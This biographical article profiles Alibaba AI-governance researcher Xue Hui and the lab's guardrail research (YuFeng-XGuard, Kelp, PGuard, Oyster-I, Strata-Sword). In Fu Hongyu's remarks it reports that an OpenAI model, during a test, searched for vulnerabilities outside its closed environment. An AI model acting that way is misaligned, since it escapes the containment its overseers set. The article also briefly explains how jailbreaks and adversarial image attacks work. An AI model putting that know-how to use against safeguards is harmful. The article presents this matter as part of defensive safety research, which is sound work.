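# Xue Hui: security work at Alibaba and leadership of its AI governance lab

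## Xue Hui's posts at Alibaba and the founding of the AI governance lab

Xue Hui (薛晖, printed as "Hui Xue" on research papers) works on security and AI governance at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. As of spring 2026, Xue was director of its Artificial Intelligence Governance and Sustainability Lab, or AAIG (人工智能治理与可持续发展实验室), which Alibaba announced on 13 July 2021. The lab builds technology to detect harmful or forbidden material on Alibaba's platforms and studies the reliability of the AI systems used to detect it.

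Some merchants on online marketplaces sell counterfeits, copy other shops' designs, open fake accounts or post banned content. A platform that doesn't stop them will lose honest merchants as well as customers. Finding and stopping such conduct is called risk control. A large marketplace has too many listings for staff to read, so it trains models to flag suspect ones based on their pictures and text.

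A seller of fake handbags who loses a listing can try to get past these models by cropping the photograph, smearing the logo or misspelling the brand. People who build detectors therefore end up studying adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. A model can also mistakenly remove an honest shop's listing, and the owner will want a reason and some assurance that other shops get the same treatment. Once companies began to offer AI that generates text and images, that AI became another source of risky content, and the methods for checking sellers' posts could be used to check its output too.

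### Titles and dates

Xue Hui's dated job titles come from two reports on the news site Huanqiu (环球网). *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要“防火墙+天花板”双管齐下* (环球网, 2023) covers a seminar on AI development and governance in Beijing on 27 December 2023. *阿里巴巴联合上海人工智能实验室发布AI白皮书* (李, 2026), by Li Wenyao, covers a conference in Shanghai.

| Date of report | Chinese title | English rendering | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2023 | 阿里巴巴科技伦理治理委员会委员 | Member of Alibaba's technology ethics governance committee | Huanqiu |
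| 27 December 2023 | 阿里巴巴安全部研究员 | Researcher in Alibaba's security department | Huanqiu |
| 1 April 2026 | 阿里巴巴人工智能治理与可持续发展实验室主任 | Director of AAIG | Li |

Neither report gives the date Xue took up a post. Xue may already have been running the lab in 2023 and appeared under other titles at a seminar on ethics, or may have become its director later.

The 2023 Huanqiu report is good evidence that Xue sat on the ethics committee, but poor evidence that Xue led it. Near the top, it credits a 负责人 ("person in charge") of the committee with a line about building a firewall for AI while breaking through its ceiling. Further down, it attributes almost the same line to Xue, whose title there is 委员, an ordinary member. Chinese news writing uses 负责人 loosely, often for whoever speaks on a body's behalf, and Huanqiu probably did so here.

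Xue may have led the Turing Lab of Alibaba Security (阿里安全图灵实验室) before AAIG, but this is unconfirmed. The 2023 title places Xue in the security department, which is consistent with that post, but it does not mention a lab or an earlier job.

Publications are the only evidence for the years before 2023. dblp, the main computer science bibliography, has an entry for *Hui Xue 0001* that gives the affiliation as Alibaba Group, Beijing, and lists work from 2018 onwards, beginning with a workshop paper on video. The affiliation is undated, so the entry does not establish when Xue joined Alibaba.

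### A professor with the same name

A professor of computer science at Southeast University in Nanjing is also named 薛晖 and works in the same broad field, machine learning. Papers usually print only the romanised form of an author's name. dblp distinguishes seven people called Hui Xue by number. Alibaba's Xue is 0001 and the Southeast University professor is 0002.

*Hui Xue*, a home page at the Nanjing university, lists Professor Xue as vice dean of the School of Computer Science and Engineering and executive deputy director of its AIIA Lab. It gives her research interests as model adaptation, kernel learning (a family of methods for finding patterns by comparing pairs of examples) and AI for the humanities. Southeast University's *薛晖* (2019) adds a mathematics degree from Nanjing Normal University in 2002, and a master's degree in 2005 and a doctorate in 2008, both from Nanjing University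 of Aeronautics and Astronautics. It refers to the professor as "she". The degrees and the pronoun apply only to the professor. Papers by "Hui Xue" can be told apart by the author's affiliation.

### Public appearances

Xue's only firmly sourced public appearance as head of the lab was at the Shanghai Pujiang AI academic conference (上海浦江AI学术年会), shortly before Li's report of 1 April 2026. Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory released a white paper there called 《守己利他:智能时代做负责任的技术》, roughly "Discipline yourself and benefit others: responsible technology in the age of intelligence".

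Xue said that AI worldwide was moving from being good at talking (很能说) to being good at doing (很能干), and had to become very safe (很安全) as well. Agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks instead of only answering as a chatbot does, had spread quickly since the previous year. They were allocating resources and executing complex tasks on their own, and Xue said the risks were now emerging at the same time.

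Zhang Rong (张荣), head of security at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, gave the technical explanation. Zhang compared an agent that users assemble themselves to a safe left outside the front door, where theft is not certain but nobody can vouch for the contents. Zhang argued that packaged products with built-in security were the better choice, citing Qoder and MuleRun as examples.

According to Li, Alibaba tries to make the underlying model itself secure, and then puts several layers of barriers around the system it runs in. Zhang attributed most of the danger to two steps in an agent's work, calling tools and executing code. Both depend on how well the model writes code, so Alibaba made training material from real software vulnerabilities, on the order of ten million samples, and used it at several stages of training its Qwen models. Li reports that Qwen's code then ranked first for security among open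 models on the SecCodeBench benchmark, but gives no scores.

At the white paper's launch, Xue made the general case for safety, while the other speaker, from a different unit, explained how Alibaba secures its models. The fact that AAIG's director spoke at the launch does not show that the lab did the engineering in the white paper.

Xue spoke at the Beijing seminar in December 2023 under the committee and security titles. The occasion was again a white paper, this one on AI-generated content (AIGC) from Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. According to Huanqiu, Xue argued that what people do not know about AI exceeds what they know, and that no single company, university or institution could handle its development and governance alone. The worry then was mostly about the output of generative models, but by 2026 Xue was also talking about the actions of agents.

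Most of the detail in the 2023 speech concerned medicine. Xue described a project in which Alibaba's medical AI team and several hospitals use AI to look for early pancreatic cancer in CT scans taken without contrast dye. Among more than 20,000 people, the method found 31 lesions that doctors had missed, and two of the patients, whose cancers were at an early stage, had surgery and recovered. Huanqiu's report doesn't include the number of false alarms, which is needed to judge a screening test. Xue used the project to illustrate the "ceiling" half of the slogan about firewalls and ceilings, which means that a company should extend AI's uses while containing the risks. The example also shows that Xue spoke for Alibaba's AI work in general, well outside security.

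### The lab at its launch

AAIG was almost five years old by the time of the Shanghai speech. *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, an undated launch notice carried by the Hong Kong broker uSmart Securities, describes the lab's remit more fully. The lab was to work on sustainable, reliable, trustworthy and usable AI. It was also to build mechanisms of trust for the digital economy, punish conduct that harms merchants and users, protect and encourage innovation, and so keep the platform economy healthy.

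This is mostly risk-control vocabulary. "Governance" in the lab's name covers policing a marketplace as well as policing AI. "Sustainability" has little to do with the environment, since uSMART applies the word to AI technology and platform business and mentions neither energy nor climate.

The research areas also appear, in the same order, in Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory*, a short item from a site that covers AI research. Neither report attaches examples to them, so the marketplace uses that follow are illustrations:

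- Multimodal analysis reads a listing's text, pictures and video together, which helps when an innocent title sits above a photograph of a counterfeit.
- Adversarial learning trains a model on inputs that someone has altered to fool it, such as a logo with a few strokes changed.
- Causal networks model which events bring about which others, and could help tell a run of refunds that a fraud ring set off from one that followed a courier's delays.
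- Multi-agent reinforcement learning has several programs learn by trial and error in a shared setting, and a platform could use it to rehearse how dishonest sellers might adapt to a new rule.
- Fairness research tests whether a model's errors or recommendations fall unevenly on different groups of shoppers or sellers.
- Interpretability research looks for reasons that a person can follow, for instance the grounds on which a model flagged a shop.

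Xue's publications match some parts of this list better than others. Xue's papers in dblp include work from 2020 on recognising brands, finding copied fashion designs and detecting deepfakes (videos in which AI has altered or replaced a face), as well as a 2022 paper on offensive language and a 2023 paper on fairness tests for recommender systems. No title up to 2024 mentions causal networks or multi-agent reinforcement learning, though colleagues may have pursued both without Xue, or built them into products without publishing.

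The 2020 papers also predate the lab's announcement. Synced credits AAIG and Tsinghua University with a benchmark for attacks on AI models and defences against them in June 2021, a month before Alibaba announced the lab, and the lab had a staff of a hundred or more on its first day. Most likely, the announcement on 13 July 2021 gave a public name and a wider brief to people who were already doing the work.

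That makes it harder to say who founded AAIG. Neither Synced nor uSMART mentions Xue or any other head of the lab. Li, writing in 2026, calls Xue its director (主任) but doesn't discuss the lab's origins. No source found so far describes Xue as the founder.

The two launch reports differ on the lab's size. According to Synced, it employed 120 researchers, who were working on more than 200 AI applications inside and outside Alibaba. uSMART reports "more than a hundred" algorithm engineers and gives the 200 figure for a single product, Green Net (绿网), Alibaba's AI service for detecting risky content. It says Green Net was in use in more than 200 settings inside and outside the group and had served over 10,000 business customers.

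The staff figures are compatible, since 120 is more than a hundred, although "researcher" suggests a different job from "algorithm engineer". The reports conflict on the figure of 200. Both use the words "inside and outside" Alibaba for it and cover the same topics in the same order, so they probably shorten the same company announcement, and Synced's version looks like the looser summary. uSMART's version is also more plausible because 200 separate applications would have little more than half a researcher each, whereas one detection service can easily run in 200 places.

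On that reading, the 200 measures how widely Alibaba had deployed one service and is weak evidence of the breadth of the lab's research. uSMART does not define a "setting". The figure of 10,000 customers is cumulative (累計服務), so it counts every business that Green Net had ever served, and the number of active customers in July 2021 could have been much lower. Neither report gives any measure of how well the service worked, such as the share of risky items it caught or how often it flagged harmless ones.

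### The ethics committee and the AI Governance Center

Two other bodies at Alibaba have names that are easily confused with AAIG's. One is the technology ethics governance committee (科技伦理治理委员会), which dates from 2022, a year after the lab's launch, and on which Xue sat in 2023. According to the company's own account, published by Alibaba Cloud, the committee was to design and implement an ethical framework for AI, with rules and accountability measures, in areas that included algorithms and privacy. Seven outside experts from technology, law and philosophy were to join staff from Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, and from the company's legal and compliance teams.

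Cheng Li, then Alibaba's chief technology officer, headed the committee at its start and said that it aimed to be "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". By November 2025 the chair was Wu Zeming (吴泽明), also the group's chief technology officer, according to Huanqiu's *阿里巴巴发布AI向善行动报告 AI向善是技术走向成熟的试炼场* (2025). Having the technology chief as chair gives the committee direct access to the people who build Alibaba's technology, but it also means that the committee's independence depends heavily on the seven outsiders.

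The AI Governance Center belongs to Alibaba Research Institute (阿里研究院, or AliResearch) and works on policy. Its director is Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇). According to HKU's *Fu Hongyu* (2025), a biography on the University of Hong Kong's site, Fu is responsible for research on AI governance and on data regulation and policy, and is also director of the institute's Data Economy Center and head researcher of the group's ethics committee. Fu also holds academic posts at two universities, one of them Tsinghua.

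Fu spoke to the press in Chengdu on 25 July 2026, during a week of digital policy events held under APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies. Cai Ding (蔡, 2026) reported the interview in *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇：摒弃“价格战”表象，开源生态与敏捷治理将重塑AI产业格局*. Fu mainly discussed what China calls agile governance (敏捷治理), in which regulators set clear red lines for companies, supervise both the services people use and the underlying models, and rely on standards bodies to adopt good practice quickly. Asked about regional coordination, Fu argued against a single regulator imposed from above and said that poorer economies should first gain basic capacity, after which common procedures could bring safety standards closer together.

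Fu also discussed AI agents that act on their own, a topic Xue had covered in a speech a few months earlier. During a test, an OpenAI model had searched for software vulnerabilities on its own, outside the closed environment meant to contain it. Fu saw this as evidence of an imbalance between attack and defence in computer security, and proposed using AI to defend infrastructure, a task for which Fu thought Chinese open models were well suited. Fu focused on what a country's networks need, whereas Xue had treated such agents as something a developer must make safe. The difference fits their jobs, but the comparison rests on two short press reports, and they may well agree.

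As far as these sources show, the lab builds detection and safety technology, the committee sets principles and assigns responsibility, and the center studies regulation and presents Alibaba's views on it. The sources don't describe a reporting line between the lab and the committee, or state whether the committee can stop a product. They link the two only through individuals. Xue was a member of the committee in 2023, and Cai describes Fu as leading the committee's research group in 2026.

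It is also unclear who wrote Alibaba's series of governance reports. The title of the first, 《AI治理与可持续发展实践白皮书》 (2022), repeats the lab's name almost word for word, which could suggest that the lab wrote it. However, HKU lists among Fu's writings a report called *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI*, which may be the same document or a related one. Xue spoke at the release of the 2023 edition. For the third report, released in December 2024, Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (2024) names a vice president, Qian Lei, as the speaker. Qian described combining safer models with stronger protection around them, much the same scheme that Zhang Rong set out in Shanghai in 2026. Speaking at one of these launches is weak evidence that either Xue or Qian wrote the report.

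## Research published with Xue as an author

Research papers are better evidence of Xue's work than speeches and white papers, because they list the people who took part. Xue's papers from 2020 deal mostly with pictures and video, but by 2025 Xue and colleagues at the lab were working on how to keep chatbots from giving harmful answers.

### From image classifiers to language models

The lab's 2021 benchmark with Tsinghua University covered attacks on AI models and defences against them. In the classic attack, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier changes its label, for instance from "handbag" to "umbrella". Researchers had proposed many defences by then, but each team tended to test its own defence against attacks it had picked. A defence could do well in the paper that introduced it and fail once someone designed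 an attack against it. A shared benchmark runs the same attacks on every defence, so readers can compare the scores.

Synced, the source for the benchmark, does not mention Xue, so it is evidence of the team's interests and not of Xue's own work.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give a forbidden answer. Users can find one by rewording a request, such as by presenting it as a scene in a play, until the model complies. *Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of how well models withstand jailbreaks in Chinese and English. Xue is the twelfth of its thirteen authors.

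The lab has published on both defences that Zhang Rong described in Shanghai, a safer model and barriers around it. *Oyster-I* (2025) is about the first. Its title page lists the lab but no individuals, so this report attributes it to the lab and not specifically to Xue.

The paper is based on the observation that many people who ask risky questions mean no harm. A worried parent may ask about an unproven remedy for a sick child, and a flat refusal may send them to a worse source. The lab therefore trained a model to answer safely but still usefully, for example by acknowledging the parent's worry and suggesting a safe alternative. The method treats the conversation as a leader-follower game, in which the model chooses its answer based on how the user will probably react. It also assesses the kind of risk, its severity and the user's apparent intent separately, whereas ordinary refusal training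 sorts questions into safe and unsafe.

The model scored 0.5627 on the lab's own benchmark for constructive answers, ahead of other open models but behind OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.6075. It gave safe answers to 93.94% of the most serious questions, compared with 79.00% for GPT-5. The lab designed both the questions and the score, so these results mainly show that the training did what the lab intended. Finding out whether users end up better off would require a study of what people do after a refusal.

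### YuFeng-XGuard

The lab's most detailed work on barriers is a guardrail model, a separate model that checks a language model's prompts and answers for risk. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes it and lists Xue last among nine core contributors. The lab released two versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other with 0.6 billion.

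YuFeng-XGuard sorts text into 28 risk categories grouped under nine dimensions: crimes and illegal activities, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics and morality, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, inappropriate suggestions, and risks involving minors. "Inappropriate suggestions" covers unqualified advice on finance, medicine and law.

These categories come from S-Eval, a safety test for language models published in 2025. Xue and four other core contributors to YuFeng-XGuard were among S-Eval's twelve authors. The YuFeng-XGuard team wrote that it wanted an established, open scheme because a new one of its own could introduce biases, but this scheme was already partly its own. The overlap matters for the results because S-Eval also supplied training data and several of the tests.

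The team gathered its training data from many publicly available safety datasets. Some contained only prompts, so the team had several language models write the missing answers. These included models with their safety training removed, which supplied unsafe examples. The team also had models rewrite evasive answers into helpful, harmless ones, to teach the guardrail to let such answers through. Without that training, the guardrail might block the answers that Oyster-I aims to give.

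To label the data, an annotator model gave each sample a risk category and a written reason, and a more capable verifier model checked both. The team used models such as DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters for these roles. Some new labels contradicted the original ones because the collections defined "unsafe" differently. These samples made up about 10% of the data, and the team removed some of them.

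The final set had 2.8 million samples but fewer distinct items, because the team wrote each item into several instruction templates. The team also acknowledges in the paper that the guardrail can pick up biases from the models that labelled the data.

The 0.6B version learned by distillation, in which a small model is trained to match the probabilities that a large one gives to each possible output. It did not receive the training for dynamic policies, which are rules an operator can give a guardrail at the time of use.

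### A question about medicine doses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" The operator's software puts the question into a fixed instruction that lists a code for each category, such as "med" for medicine, "ph" for physical health and "sec" for safe. YuFeng-XGuard's first output token (a word or piece of a word) is one of these codes, and the probability the model assigns to it is its confidence. Here, the code might be "med", with a probability of 0.62.

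The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the decision follows a simple rule:

Unsafe if *s* ≥ *τ*, otherwise safe,

where *s* is the probability of the predicted risk category and *τ* is the operator's threshold for it. At 0.5, the value the team used for prompts in its tests, the question counts as unsafe. A health service that expects such questions could raise the medicine threshold to 0.8 and let it through, while keeping the threshold for weapons at 0.5.

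The rule applies the threshold only to the predicted category's score. If the model gave 0.40 to medicine and 0.35 to physical health, the question would pass at a threshold of 0.5, although the two scores add up to 0.75. Operators would need to allow for this wherever two categories overlap.

The software can stop after the first token, which keeps the check fast. If a reviewer wants a reason, the model then writes one, for example that the user is asking for dosage advice that should come from a professional. The model writes the reason after making the decision, so the reason cannot have influenced the decision.

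An experiment in the paper gives another reason to be cautious about these explanations. When the team made a trained version explain before classifying, its F1 score fell on all eight groups of tests, by up to 0.023. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases caught. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels largely fixed the problem, but it did little to improve the quick first-token decision, so the team left it out of the released model. An explanation can still help a reviewer, but it is weak evidence of why the model flagged something.

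The operator can add a dynamic policy to the instruction. One of the paper's sample policies counts text as a medicine risk only if it encourages people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. Under that policy, the model should return "sec" for the paracetamol question without retraining. A children's app could instead treat every question about doses as a risk.

To teach this, the team had another model write rules that either kept or reversed the original verdict on a text. YuFeng-XGuard then had to follow the rule instead of relying only on its usual classification of the content. It learned to apply new categories better than changes to existing ones. On a test with new rules for an online shop, it scored 0.91, against 0.77 for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, OpenAI's larger open guardrail. When the rules widened or narrowed existing categories, as in the paracetamol example, it scored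 0.75, and about a third of its alarms were false. An ordinary Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored slightly higher on both tests, at 0.95 and 0.77, but had to reason at length before each answer.

The shop test resembles the lab's older work on marketplaces. In one of the paper's examples, a shop bans hunting tools and other restricted goods, and YuFeng-XGuard flags a request to write an ad for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. Its confidence is 0.67, so a shop could allow such listings by raising the threshold above that.

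### Results against Qwen3Guard and other rivals

Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba's Qwen team, is among YuFeng-XGuard's closest rivals. It labels borderline content "controversial", which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode lets pass. Operators choose between these two modes, whereas YuFeng-XGuard lets them set a threshold for each category and, in the 8B version, use written rules.

The table gives F1 scores from *YuFeng-XGuard* for tests on users' prompts. PolyGuard, a guardrail for 17 languages, had the highest average among the outside models.

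| Test | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Qwen3Guard 8B (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.887 | 0.818 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.826 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.723 | 0.755 | 0.681 | 0.811 |
| OR-Bench | 0.419 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.215 |
| S-Eval | 0.925 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.727 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.932 | 0.972 | 0.943 | 0.884 |
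| ToxicChat | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.637 | 0.813 |
| WildGuard | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.885 | 0.851 |
| XSTest | 0.944 | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.893 |
| **Average** | **0.828** | **0.794** | **0.777** | **0.781** |

Nearly all of YuFeng-XGuard's lead over PolyGuard comes from OR-Bench, a test full of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. Without OR-Bench, YuFeng-XGuard averages 0.873 and PolyGuard 0.871. If S-Eval is also excluded, PolyGuard is slightly ahead. The lead on OR-Bench is still useful, since a guardrail that blocks harmless questions annoys users.

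The results are similar in the tests of chatbots' answers. YuFeng-XGuard averages 0.857 over seven tests, while Qwen3Guard 8B averages 0.836 in strict mode and 0.826 in loose mode. Without S-Eval, Qwen3Guard in loose mode leads by 0.859 to 0.849. YuFeng-XGuard's largest margins are on S-Eval material, which its contributors helped write and which was a key part of its training data.

On jailbreak prompts, it averages 0.976, against 0.937 for strict Qwen3Guard. Two of the three tests in that average come from Alibaba or S-Eval. Both models score at least 0.998 on the only outside test, StrongREJECT. Strict Qwen3Guard scores higher on multilingual prompts, at 0.857 against 0.839.

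The small version may be the more useful result. It has less than a tenth of the 8B model's parameters but scores almost as well, averaging 0.825 on prompts and 0.848 on answers. An operator who doesn't need dynamic policies would lose little by using it.

### Checking answers during generation

Most chatbots show an answer word by word, so a guardrail that checks only the finished answer may act after the user has read something harmful. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem three months before YuFeng-XGuard appeared. Xue is the last of its eight authors.

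Kelp is a small add-on with 20 million parameters. It uses the protected model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it generates text, so it doesn't need to run a second large model. After each token, Kelp updates a compact memory of the risk so far. One learned gate controls how quickly new evidence replaces the old, and another controls how much of the past Kelp uses to judge the new token. If the risk score crosses a threshold, the software can stop the answer.

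Training was difficult because the labels covered whole answers and didn't mark where the harm began. The team assumed that a harmful answer starts harmless and then becomes harmful. It trained Kelp to classify the first ten tokens as safe and to give the last ten the label of the whole answer, with penalties for scores that fluctuate or fall back towards safe. This assumption fits an answer that opens politely before giving dangerous instructions, but it fits less well when an answer is harmful from its first words, because training pushes Kelp to classify that opening as safe.

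The team scored Kelp under a strict rule: one alarm anywhere flags the whole answer. Its F1 on WildGuard prompts was 0.833, but only 0.509 without the special training. The best small classifier in the comparison reached 0.766. Off-the-shelf guardrails did much worse, but Kelp had trained on data from the same sources as the test, so the small classifier is the fairer comparison.

In a separate trial, Kelp cut the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%, while a general helpfulness score fell from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. Generating 1,024 tokens took 23.1 seconds with Kelp, compared with 22.7 without it.

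*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea. Like Kelp, PGuard works from the protected model's hidden states and handles images as well as text, but it combines hidden states from several layers. One of its three versions uses a gated memory much like Kelp's. Its training labels mark segments within an answer, which gives better information about where harm begins. The comparisons leave out Kelp, so they do not show how much PGuard improves on it.

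On a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced output speed by at most 2.26%. Of the unsafe answers it caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text.

*PGuard* also retests YuFeng-XGuard, providing the most recent results for the older model. Both come from the same lab, and Xue is again a core contributor, so the retest is not independent. No retest by an outside group has been found.

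The leading guardrails now score almost the same on six tests of text prompts. PGuard averages 0.836, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard 0.834, YuFeng-XGuard 0.833 and PolyGuard 0.829. YuFeng-XGuard still leads on answers, with 0.881 against 0.866 for the standard Qwen3Guard. Again, the lead depends on S-Eval. Without it, YuFeng-XGuard scores 0.876 and the standard Qwen3Guard 0.877.

YuFeng-XGuard also rarely blocks harmless prompts. On two tests of harmless questions that sound alarming, it wrongly blocked 3.97% on average, the lowest rate of any guardrail tested. The standard Qwen3Guard blocked 10.29%, and the PGuard versions blocked between 6.12% and 16.09%. YuFeng-XGuard's clearest weakness is handling expert knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. On one set of biology questions, it scored 0.210, while the best PGuard version scored 0.546.

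The lab now proposes using the two models together, with PGuard checking everything and YuFeng-XGuard reviewing only what PGuard flags. In a trial on ordinary instructions, this cut the share of blocked answers from 0.215% to 0.056%. The second check can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything PGuard misses. The lab has not shown how well PGuard works against an attacker who adapts over several turns of conversation, because its jailbreak tests use fixed prompts.

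### What Xue's place in the author lists shows

*Strata-Sword*, *Kelp*, *YuFeng-XGuard* and *PGuard* all list AAIG on the title page, so the Hui Xue they credit is almost certainly the one at Alibaba, not the professor at Southeast University. The reference to *S-Eval* gives no affiliation, but four of Xue's colleagues worked on both *S-Eval* and *YuFeng-XGuard*, so it very likely credits the same person.

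In machine learning papers, the first authors have usually done most of the experiments and writing, and the last author is often the senior person who runs the group. Xue is usually listed at or near the end, which fits someone who directs a lab. A person in that position may have chosen the research problem and guided the work every week, or may have done little more than provide staff and approve the result.

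*YuFeng-XGuard* gives slightly more detail, listing Xue as one of nine core contributors, separate from six others. It doesn't define "core" or describe what each person did. It marks the first three names as equal contributors and Jinfeng Li as the corresponding author, the person who answers questions about the work. Li is also the corresponding author of *PGuard*. The papers support calling Xue a co-author of these systems, but not crediting Xue with a particular method or with most of the work.
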